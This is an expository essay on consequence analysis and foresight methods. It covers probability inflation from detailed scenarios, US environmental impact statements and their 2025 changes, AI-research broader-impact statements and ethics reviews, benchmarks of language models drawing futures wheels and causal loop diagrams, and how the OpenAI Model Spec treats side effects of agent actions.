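More than nine in ten deaths have natural causes, so the detail brought the first estimate closer to the truth and pushed the second further away. Inflating an estimate can therefore make it more accurate. If a department has barely thought about indirect effects, the higher estimate of trouble it reaches after using a futures wheel may correct a mistake. But the rise alone is not evidence of a correction, because estimates would probably also rise for effects that will never happen.

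Experts, too, can judge an outcome more likely after considering it in detail. Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they had explored, and their estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among flexible, open-minded thinkers, who could see how each story might come true, although they otherwise tended to forecast better. Mandel and colleagues found that intelligence analysts also gave higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail, whether or not they used the structured technique.

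A related mistake is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Schoemaker thought this might explain how scenario planning works, since a vivid story could make overconfident managers take a wider range of outcomes seriously. Derbyshire and colleagues did not find the effect in their own experiment, and they report that Phadnis and colleagues (2015) did not find it in three experiments that used a different way of building scenarios. They conclude that the fallacy may not explain how scenario planning works. These results mostly do not affect the evidence for support theory, because the studies of deaths and of intelligence analysts tested a different and simpler effect.

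A department can guard against inflated probabilities with a few easy habits. Staff can write down an overall probability before they draw the wheel, and explain any later change by citing something they learned. They can describe how the plan might succeed in as much detail as how it might fail. If the outcomes are mutually exclusive, they can check that the probabilities add up to 100%.

### Preparing instead of predicting

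Many practitioners, including the makers of futures wheels, would say that accuracy isn't the goal of foresight. BetterEvaluation holds that foresight helps people prepare for whatever future arrives. In its guide, it recommends judging foresight by the quality of its process and its influence on decisions, and adds that a successful exercise may result in something not happening.

A low Brier score, which indicates accurate probability forecasts, is the wrong goal for a foresight exercise meant to support learning or flexibility. A workshop may teach a road engineer how the train company makes its decisions, even if train services never change. It can also be sensible for a department to choose a plan because it works tolerably whether traffic grows or falls, without forecasting which will happen.

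However, BetterEvaluation also says that exploring possible futures will probably reduce the risk of complete surprise. This is true only if the possibilities people explore include enough of the ones that later occur, and it supports using a technique only if people would have missed some of those without it. The claim can be tested even when the goal is preparedness. Preparing also requires probabilities, because money spent preparing for one effect can't be spent preparing for another.

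Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, saw the difficulty of prediction in national security as a reason to spend less on foresight. According to a Center for a New American Security publication (CNAS 2017), he argued in 2011 that governments should invest in equipment and procedures that can cope with rapid change. A road department following this advice might open the new lane with temporary markings so that it could later give the lane to buses. But it would still need some idea of what could go wrong to decide which parts of the plan to keep flexible.

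Researchers could test preparedness directly by asking groups to plan a road scheme, some with a foresight technique and some without. They could then tell each group that the train company is cutting its services in the third year, and give it an hour to respond. Independent judges could compare the cost and speed of the responses. Researchers should choose the surprises from the records of real schemes before the session, so that groups don't get credit for preparing only for the possibilities on their own lists.

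## What happened when consequence analysis was made compulsory

Most experiments on foresight techniques involved people who had nothing to lose if their analysis made a plan look bad. An agency that wants to build a road, or a researcher who wants to publish a paper, has a reason to play down possible harms. But American federal agencies have had to analyse the environmental effects of their own plans since 1970, and some AI researchers have had a similar duty since 2020.

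### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the responsible agency must publish an environmental impact statement that describes the effects and compares the project with alternatives.

The original act didn't distinguish direct from indirect effects. In 1973 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the act created, issued guidelines in which it asked agencies to cover secondary effects. It made this binding in regulations in 1978. It defined indirect effects as those that an action causes and that are "later in time or farther removed in distance, but are still reasonably foreseeable", such as changes in land use and population growth. Agencies also had to consider cumulative effects, meaning what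 a project adds to the effects of other past, present and foreseeable projects.

If federal money had paid for part of the motorway widening, the agency would have had to consider both the exhaust fumes from the new lane and the car-dependent suburbs. Agencies often began with a shorter environmental assessment to decide whether a project needed a full statement. If it did, they published a draft, invited comments from the public and other agencies, and answered them in the final version.

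Opponents could sue if they thought the analysis was inadequate, and judges asked whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the effects. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA prohibits uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so an agency could predict that congestion would return within five years and build the lane anyway. If the agency had ignored that possibility, a court could cancel the approval and make it redo the analysis.

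This kind of enforcement probably made predictions vaguer. Courts hear these cases before a project has had most of its effects, so an agency can lose for omitting an effect but hardly ever for predicting one wrongly. The safest response is to mention every possible effect in cautious language, which produces a long document with many false alarms and few checkable predictions.

### Audits of the predictions

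Paul Culhane compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what happened, and published the results in 1987. Most of the forecasts were imprecise and gave no figures. Fewer than 30% were clearly close to the outcome, but few were clearly wrong either, largely because vague forecasts are hard to contradict.

In Australia, Ralf Buckley (1991) audited predictions that contained figures. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% means the prediction matched the outcome exactly. Predictions that understated the impact were less accurate, averaging 33%, than those that matched or overstated it, which averaged 53%.

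Buckley could test only a small part of what Australian agencies and developers had predicted, because most predictions were too vague or nobody had collected the data to check them. Projects with good monitoring may also have had better predictions. The headline figures from the two audits don't separate direct effects from indirect ones, which are usually harder to predict. They also don't show what planners would have foreseen without a legal duty, so the audits measure the quality of the documents but not the benefit of requiring them.

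### The American changes of 2025

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court considered how far along a chain of consequences an agency has to look. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had approved it after preparing an impact statement of about 3,600 pages. A federal appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board hadn't fully analysed the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil where it was delivered.

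The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that NEPA did not require the board to consider the effects of upstream and downstream projects that were separate in time and place from the railway. Three justices agreed with the result but relied on a narrower argument about the limits of the board's powers.

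Courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" when reviewing their decisions about what an impact statement should cover. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Supreme Court clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. Perkins Coie's law firm note, *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, adds that a court doesn't always have to cancel an approval while the agency repairs a faulty analysis. A successful lawsuit may therefore no longer stop construction.

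In the motorway example, the ruling sets the system boundary between the project's own effects and those of separate projects. Traffic returning to the widened road is an effect of the project itself, and the Court accepted that such effects can count even if they appear later or farther away. But a suburb that a developer builds because of the road is a separate project, so an agency could probably leave out its effects. The agency may still choose to study the suburb, and courts should defer to that choice too.

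At the same time, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew the government's regulations, including their definitions of indirect and cumulative effects, effective 11 April 2025. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the council confirmed the removal without changes on 8 January 2026, after concluding that it has no authority to issue regulations that bind other agencies.

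NEPA remained in force, including a 2023 amendment requiring analysis of "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects, but each agency's own procedures became the main source of detailed rules. In non-binding guidance from September 2025, the council told agencies that they need not analyse the effects of other projects separate in time or place, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. That was the position in January 2026, when Pillsbury also noted renewed interest in Congress in changing NEPA further.

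### Impact statements for AI research

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and for theoretical work, researchers could write that it was not applicable.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Researchers effectively declined to provide one for about 10% of papers, including a quarter of theory papers and 2% of papers on applications. The shortest statements were just the words "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, was 4,337 words long and covered subjects such as misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis.

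For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements to see what authors wrote about.

| Subject mentioned | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Who might be affected | 64% |
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias or fairness | 24% |
| Who should act to prevent harm | 24% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| When effects might appear | 10% |
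| Employment and productivity | 6% |

Only 10% of the statements mentioned timing, and those usually distinguished only between immediate and long-term effects, so hardly any of the statements can have contained a prediction with a deadline.

Some were still specific. One team had developed an algorithm to help plan the work of community health workers. The team warned that because the algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at once, it might encourage organisations to replace the workers with automated calls and texts. Counting jobs could show whether this second-order consequence had occurred. By contrast, another team wrote that its method, like any of its kind, could have military uses. This is true of a whole field, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about that paper.

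Several authors expected more efficient methods to save energy. They may be right, but greater efficiency can also lead people to run more computation, just as a faster road attracts more drivers. An author who considers only the energy saved per calculation misses this second-order consequence.

Authors had little reason to go further. NeurIPS set no standard of quality for the statements, as Ashurst and colleagues point out. Nanayakkara and colleagues note that it also gave confusing guidance, telling authors that the statement alone could not cause a rejection but that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. In a small survey that both studies cite, most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statement. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in research funding, where funders'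 application forms tend to ask about public benefits, so applicants have little reason to disclose harms.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after a survey in which authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. It introduced a checklist whose questions included whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for the new requirements, but authors could use it for other content. The statements had been compulsory for only one year, which Ashurst and colleagues think was too short to judge what they could have become with better guidance and examples.

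### Whether criticism changed the research

Conferences also let reviewers flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what authors did after reviewers flagged their papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. They chose ICLR because it publishes rejected papers and their reviews. Of 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, and the researchers found later versions of 446.

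| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods or procedures, such as consent or data access | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues looked more closely at 25 of the cases and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Reviewers at the next conference might never learn of the original concern. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data.

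The 17% figure could overstate or understate the flags' influence. Some authors might have changed their methods without a flag. Others may have abandoned a harmful project because of one, and their papers would not be among the 446. The study also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes before publication. A useful comparison would be how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, since they may ignore much of that too.

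### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University tried to influence projects earlier. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with applications for grants from the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants must describe the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the world, and explain how they will reduce them. The organisers added the second requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely.

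At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. If they have serious concerns, the researchers have to respond, sometimes several times. HAI makes the final decision but doesn't release the money until the review is complete.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 41 proposals. The panel asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. One team was developing an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor might do this by focusing on students who were already likely to stay, at the expense of those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project. In response to a separate concern about teachers' jobs, they also committed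 to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher present.

Panel members raised risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned on 26 of the 35 small grants. This is good evidence that an outside reader broadens an analysis, though nobody has checked how many of the additional risks were real. In a survey, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, but only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. One of the four was considering making privacy the project's main research question. Another interviewee said the panel's advice might have helped, but the data collection was already finished.

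Bernstein and colleagues both designed and evaluated the review. Their survey had no comparison group, and some researchers had applied for the grants partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The process has at least proved practical on a larger scale. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in funding by November 2024.

According to the same account, bias came up as a risk in 80% of HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These may well be common problems, but a warning that applies to four projects in five doesn't help a funder choose between them. The panel adds most when it identifies how a particular design could cause harm, as it did with the AI tutor.

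### What made a duty more than paperwork

The three duties differ in ways that help explain their results.

| | Federal impact statements | NeurIPS statements | Stanford review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable predictions | Few | Hardly any | Not required, but researchers commit to safeguards |
| Outside readers | The public, other agencies and courts | Paper reviewers, with ethics experts for flagged papers | Academics from several fields |
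| Timing | Before approval | After most of the research | Before funding |
| Power to change the plan | Courts can require more analysis | None from the statement alone | No money until the review is complete |
| Follow-up | Rare | None required | Planned annual check |

The power to change a plan seems to matter most when reviewers have it early. A NeurIPS reviewer could object to how researchers had collected their data, but by then the researchers could hardly collect it again. The Stanford panel could ask for a different design while the project was still easy to change. Courts could stop a federal project, but they used that power to enforce complete documents, which gave agencies more reason to lengthen the documents than to improve the plan.

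Outside readers also need to know enough to see what the planner missed, as a train company manager might on the road scheme. They also need time to study the plan and a way to discuss it with the people responsible. Nishi and colleagues interviewed one researcher who dismissed a reviewer for repeating an objection to text the authors had already removed.

None of the duties reliably produced predictions that someone later compared with events. Stanford's annual check, made when researchers report on their grants, could show whether they kept their promises but not whether the safeguards worked. Unless someone compares predictions with outcomes, a panel can't learn which of its warnings tend to be right. This is inexpensive to fix. For example, a road department could publish ten dated predictions with its plan and set aside money for an independent body to check them after five years.

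However, these lessons come from three very different settings, and Stanford's better results may be partly due to its small scale, its willing participants or the prospect of a grant. A funder could test the features separately by randomly assigning some proposals to an outside panel and asking the other applicants only for a written statement.

### Deterrence and delay

Requiring statements might do some good even when the statements themselves are poor. A department that knows it will have to publish a scheme's effects and defend them in court may drop a bad scheme before anyone writes a statement. An agency can also avoid preparing a full statement by changing a project until its effects are no longer significant. Audits of finished statements miss both benefits. One engineer in the Stanford study described a similar effect on a smaller scale, saying the team spent two hours thinking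 of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want the panel to catch it overlooking obvious harms.

Deterrence is hard to measure because abandoned plans leave few records. It may also stop the wrong plans. If a duty deters people mainly because it is burdensome, it will discourage a useful railway as much as a useless road, and opponents with good lawyers can slow down either. It deters bad plans more than good ones only if the analysis lets outsiders tell them apart, so the quality of the documents still matters.

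Critics say the main result has been delay. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presents the removal of the NEPA regulations as a cure for decades of failure in approving projects. The Council on Environmental Quality had earlier found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. The analysis doesn't account for all of that time, because agencies also design projects, negotiate and look for money during those years.

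Suppose a review delays 20 worthwhile road schemes by a year, and each scheme would have brought a net benefit of $10 million in that year. The delay costs $200 million. If a typical bad scheme would lose $50 million, the review has to stop four of them to break even. A three-month review would have to stop only one. These invented figures show why critics and supporters can both be right about different reviews.

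Delay is a much weaker objection to the NeurIPS statements. If each statement took two hours, the statements for the 1,898 accepted papers would have taken about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work, and rejected papers would have added more. That is a small amount of work for a whole research field, though it accomplishes little if the statements don't change any research.

Researchers could estimate the effect of NEPA by comparing similar projects that the law does and does not cover, such as road schemes with and without federal funding. They would need to record schemes when departments first propose them, so that those abandoned later are still counted. They would also need to allow for differences between the two groups, since federal money tends to go to larger roads.

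## How well AI systems carry out these techniques

A consequence analysis takes skilled people many hours, so researchers have tried giving parts of the work to LLMs. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared futures wheels that an LLM made for four AI products with wheels that people made. The products were a companion chatbot, a soft toy that answers children's questions about science, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers. Companion chatbots are already widely used, while the app is only a concept.

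### Futures wheels made by AI

Six agents worked on each wheel. An agent here is a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with an assigned attitude to AI, such as alarmed, curious or enthusiastic. The procedure goes like this:

1. Each agent lists first-order consequences of the product, without seeing the other agents' answers.
2. It lists second-order consequences of each of these.
3. It lists third-order consequences that are "systemic", meaning large enough to affect international markets, public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
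4. It sorts these into risks, benefits and unclear cases.
5. An LLM merges the six lists and removes duplicates.

The attitudes are there to keep the wheel from being one-sided. In a trial without them, over 90% of the third-round entries were risks.

The team made 30 wheels for each product, and few new risks appeared after about the twentieth. A wheel for the toy had 86 consequences on average, of which 32 were risks and 27 remained after the last step. The griefbot led to 110 consequences and 47 separate risks.

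For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople made wheels individually. The experts included teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the app. In each group, 24 people had no help and 18 could ask an LLM for suggestions. Three sets of judges then assessed the risks without knowing where they came from.

| Judges | What they assessed | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 170 experts recruited online | 110 risks from the AI wheels | 2,331 |
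| 120 other experts recruited online | 89 risks from people's wheels | 1,030 |
| 7 specialists, whom the team also interviewed | Risks from both sources, for every product except the chatbot | – |

The online experts considered 103 of the 110 AI-generated risks systemic, and the specialists considered about three-quarters of them systemic. Experts who made wheels without help listed 7 to 17 risks per product, and the share that counted as systemic ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the assisted-dying app. With AI suggestions, experts listed 23 to 32 risks, but systemic risks made up no more than 63% of any group's list. The human-generated risks scored lower for novelty, though the judges thought them more likely and more severe.

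The agents clearly covered a wider range of risks than six people did, but the comparison exaggerates their lead. Their instructions included a definition of a systemic consequence and a request for one, so an agent that followed them would score well. Ratings counted only if the online judge had agreed that a sample risk was systemic, which excluded anyone with a stricter view. Different online experts also rated the two sets of risks and may have used the scales differently.

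The larger problem is that all of these results are ratings, and nobody compared the risks with later events. The griefbot risks include courts worldwide overloaded by lawsuits about avatars, and the collapse of the legal and moral frameworks for personal identity. They averaged at least 3.57 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), but it is hard to believe that most of them will happen. The published risks also have no dates or amounts, so they don't meet the standard for catching an effect.

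The wording of the prompts may have made this worse. Fröhling and colleagues told the agents to express each consequence "as a present certainty, not as a future possibility". This wording hides the uncertainty that builds up along a chain. A department that tries the method could ask for the probability of each link and multiply these probabilities.

The specialists' comments are more informative than the scores. The specialists set aside some risks, such as data breaches, as too general because they can happen with any AI product. They doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. They also disagreed. Of the two who assessed the assisted-dying app, one considered 58% of its risks systemic and the other 92%.

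The specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse, and whether a school or the police would ever find out. A toy company can act on this before launch by deciding who should receive such information. It can do much less about "weakened global cooperation", which an agent also traced to the toy. None of the agents' risks concerned the environment, although a specialist soon thought of electronic waste from discarded toys.

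A stronger model might do better. In a side test of ten runs per model, GPT-5 produced about 122 consequences per wheel, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 mini and 84 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team used GPT-4.1 mini because GPT-5 cost roughly 75 times as much per run. The experts never rated GPT-5's risks, so its extra entries could be real effects or more false alarms.

Data leakage is also a problem for AI-made wheels, since an LLM may just be repeating what it has read. If it listed the return of congestion as a consequence of the motorway, this would help staff who had never heard of induced travel, but it wouldn't show that the LLM can find an effect nobody has described. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs tend to recombine what people have already anticipated.

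Researchers can't easily test an LLM by asking it to predict the effects of a road that opened fifteen years ago, since its training data may include what happened next. They would need to use plans whose effects appeared after the training data ends, or record predictions now and check them later.

LLMs can also support people who do the thinking themselves. Blip, an early aid that Pang and colleagues presented in 2024 and tried with 15 researchers, helps people explore the undesirable consequences of digital technologies. People who use any such aid may stop looking once they have seen a long list. Staff can guard against this by first writing down the consequences they foresee, as participants in Future Ripples workshops do before they hear from one another.

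### Drawing causal loop diagrams from text

In most AI work on causal loop diagrams, an LLM picks out the variables, arrows and signs from a text that already describes the causes. In 2024 the System Dynamics Bot, an early program of this kind, found about 60% of the links. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation*, Liu and Keith (2025) tested four combinations of prompting techniques on simple textbook examples. With carefully designed prompts, LLMs produced diagrams about as good as those of expert modellers.

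The task is harder when the text tells a story instead of stating causes one by one. In *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o three stories from a textbook that also diagrams each one. They tried five prompts, ranging from one that only asked for the result to one that explained the steps of modelling and described common patterns of loops.

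They scored the links with two measures. Recall is the share of the textbook's links that the LLM found, and precision is the share of the LLM's links that are in the textbook. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Story | F1 with the simplest prompt | F1 with the fullest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing covers a cash shortage, but interest makes it worse | 0.46 | 1.00 |
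| Growth runs into a limit | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| People overuse a shared resource | 0.17 | 0.18 |

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o found 75% of the textbook's links in the borrowing story, but only a third of the links it proposed were in the textbook. Its perfect score with the fullest prompt is less impressive because that prompt described the pattern it was supposed to find. A planner with a new problem may not know which pattern to describe. Even with the fullest prompt, GPT-4o did badly on the third and most complicated story.

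*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested newer models on 53 tasks. The table shows each model's best result across the settings tested.

| Model | Extract a diagram from a text (24 tasks) | Add to an existing diagram (8) | Follow rules about content (18) | Causal reasoning (3) | Total (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 24 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 45 |
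| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 43 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 1 | 14 | 2 | 40 |

These models are very good at extracting a diagram from a text, so the 60% from 2024 is out of date. But some of the remaining errors matter for foresight. Models had particular trouble when one thing affects another through a step that the text doesn't mention. Planners would want help finding these missing steps more than effects the text already states.

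When a task limited the number of links, models that run on their developers' servers added too many about a third of the time. In a foresight exercise, adding too many links would produce false alarms.

In the causal reasoning tasks, models had to identify second-order effects, such as one that passes through a balancing loop. The low scores are a warning sign, but three tasks are too few to support a conclusion, since a model with a 50% chance of passing each task would fail all three 12.5% of the time. Leitch also ran the test with a single random seed, the number that sets the randomness in a model's answers, so runs with other seeds might rank the models differently.

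Writing the simulation behind a diagram is a further step. Botello and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Frydenlund and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT often produced incomplete or incorrect system dynamics and agent-based models. LLMs have become much better at programming since then, so the study needs repeating, though a program that runs without errors could still contain the wrong feedback loops.

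### Matching an expert is not matching the world

All of these tests compare the LLM's diagram with one that a person drew or approved, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the diagram is wrong. In one of its answers to the borrowing story, GPT-4o used the variable "cash availability" where the textbook has "need for cash". This reversed some of the signs, just as replacing "journey time" with "average speed" would in the driver loop, and GPT-4o got credit for only 25% of the textbook's links. When Botello and colleagues checked the diagram by hand, they gave it full marks.

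They also tried counting the loops, which avoids penalising a different choice of words. Their score is

½ × (1 − |R − R′| / R + 1 − |B − B′| / B),

where R and B are the numbers of reinforcing and balancing loops in the textbook, and R′ and B′ are the numbers in the LLM's diagram. If the textbook has one of each and the LLM draws one reinforcing loop and two balancing ones, the score is 0.5. But a diagram with the right number of loops gets a perfect score even if the loops are about the wrong things, so this measure doesn't replace a careful reader.

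A high score can be just as misleading. Suppose the road department gives an LLM a memo that describes eight causal links and doesn't mention the trains. A diagram with exactly those eight links gets an F1 score of 1.00. If the LLM adds the three links of the train loop, the diagram is more useful to the department, but its precision falls to 8/11, or 73%, and its F1 score falls to 0.84.

The text may also contain a mistake. Glenn's highway loop, for example, leaves out journey time, so an LLM that copied it exactly would get full marks for a loop of the wrong type.

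Researchers could test LLMs against a known reality by writing a simulation of a town, because they would know every loop in it. They could give an LLM reports from several simulated officials, each of whom knows part of the system, and compare the diagram it draws with the simulation's equations. This would show whether the LLM can put together a loop that no single report describes. The main argument for having people draw diagrams as a group is that they can find such loops.

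Until someone runs such a test, a department can ask the LLM to quote the sentence that supports each arrow and mark any arrow without one as an assumption. Staff can then check the quotations and investigate the assumptions. This resembles the table of observed and assumed effects in the Dutch pandemic project.

Leitch also tested whether LLMs could find errors in a model, explain how its loops produce its behaviour, and coach someone through the next steps in building it. The published scores are for LLMs that people can run on their own computers. In their best settings, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed all the coaching tests, 67% of the explanation tests and 50% of the error tests. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed a third of the explanation tests and none of the coaching or error tests.

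The error tests are the most relevant to a department that wants its own diagram checked. Their prompts are very long because they include the full model, and some LLMs ran out of computer memory, so those failures are weak evidence of how well the LLMs reason. An LLM that catches half of the errors is useful as an extra check, but staff shouldn't assume that a model is sound because the LLM found nothing wrong with it.

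### Agents that don't use their simulator

A good analysis helps only if it affects what happens next. An AI agent that carries out a task step by step therefore needs to look ahead at the right moments and act on what it finds. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by offering agents a simulator. At each step, the agent could either act or first try an action in the simulator without changing the real situation.

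The agents ran on nine models from the GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL families, all of which can interpret images. Four tasks required them to act:

- cross a frozen lake without falling in
- find the way to a place
- move objects with a robot arm
- push boxes onto marked squares

In these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. It might help in the box game, for example, because a box pushed into a corner can't come out again. Without the simulator, GPT-5 solved only 6% of these puzzles.

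The simulator didn't reliably help. On average, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on the four tasks when they had access to it. Across all the experiments, some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time. Making agents simulate every action first didn't solve the problem.

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to how agents chose what to simulate, interpreted the result, and used it in the next decision. Some agents simulated only one possible future, so they had nothing to compare it with. Others ignored the simulation and relied on their own confident reasoning. Within the GPT family, larger models used the simulator less often than smaller ones. The Llama models used it most but gained little.

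People can have similar trouble with a tool someone else prepared. For example, the business students given a finished causal loop diagram showed no clear benefit from it.

The tasks were short games and exercises, so the results are weak evidence about plans whose effects depend on how people react. The GPT-5 family's better results suggest that stronger models may learn to use a simulator well. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with current models on longer tasks that include some actions that look harmless at first but cause problems twenty steps later.

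### Forecasting an effect and thinking of it

LLMs have made clear progress at forecasting real events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which LLMs and people estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of about 0.08 compared with about 0.10 (lower is better), after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. That comparison is a year old, and later models may have narrowed or closed the gap.

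But such a test supplies the questions. Anyone who reads "Will the train company cut its services within five years of the motorway's opening?" already knows that train services are worth thinking about. In a consequence analysis, thinking of that question may be the hardest part.

Brier scores don't measure this ability. Suppose the widening will have ten important indirect effects. An LLM thinks of four of them and gives each a 90% chance. All four happen, so its Brier score is 0.1² = 0.01, which is excellent. If the scorer treats each of the six effects it never mentioned as a forecast of 0%, the average becomes

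(4 × 0.01 + 6 × 1) / 10 = 0.604.

This is much worse than the 0.25 scored by giving all ten effects a 50% chance. An LLM could therefore rank first in a forecasting table and still leave the department unprepared for most of its road's effects.

Forecasting an event also differs from forecasting the effect of a plan. An LLM may correctly predict that the train company will cut its services, even if the company would have cut them without the wider motorway. The department needs two forecasts, one for each choice, and the difference between them is the estimated effect of the plan. It can later check only the forecast for the choice it makes. The Freeciv test that Lee and colleagues developed avoids this problem because the software can run the same game with and without a change.

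AI-made wheels list far too many possibilities, which is one of their main weaknesses, but forecasting could still fix this. One LLM could propose consequences, and a second could rewrite each as a question with a deadline and estimate its probability with and without the plan. Staff would then start with the serious consequences that the plan makes much more likely. The second LLM couldn't add consequences that the first had missed, so people who know the trains, schools and suburbs would still need to add to the list.

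LLMs could also supply, without tiring, the many judgements that a cross-impact matrix needs. The department could check the answers with the multiplier from the Aalto method, which should be the same in both directions. Suppose an LLM gives renewed congestion a 60% chance, or 80% if the train company cuts its services. The multiplier is 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33. If the LLM gives the cuts a 40% chance, it should raise that to about 53% when told that congestion has returned. The check would catch inconsistent estimates, such as an answer of 70%, but consistent estimates could still be wrong.

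## Requiring an AI to analyse the consequences of its own plans

An AI agent that ran the motorway scheme could close lanes, order materials and sign contracts faster than the road department could think through the results. One safeguard would be to make the agent complete a consequence analysis before it acts. Parts of this idea already appear in guidance on how AI models should behave and in texts that place duties on the companies that develop them.

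### What current texts ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In an October edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models to agree a "scope of autonomy" with the user before a complex task. The scope states which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must stop and ask. OpenAI wants the scope recorded in structured fields, such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that software can enforce it. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer.

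Within the scope of its task, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files and handing work to another agent. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider making a backup, doing a dry run or writing down how to reverse the action. For example, a model asked to clean up an inbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

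Nearly all of these are first-order consequences. The dry run comes closest to a foresight technique, but it mainly reveals mistakes in carrying out an action. A dry run of the lane closures would show whether the cones fit, but not whether drivers would start using residential streets.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This wording could cover a train company's reaction to a new road, much as "reasonably foreseeable" did in the American environmental rules, but it doesn't include a method for finding such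 reactions.

The same revision made the rule on side effects easier to override. It had been a root-level rule, which users and developers can't switch off. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it is now a user-level rule, with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs. Users can explicitly override rules at that level. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports an assessment by the AI model Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, because users could already allow the same things.

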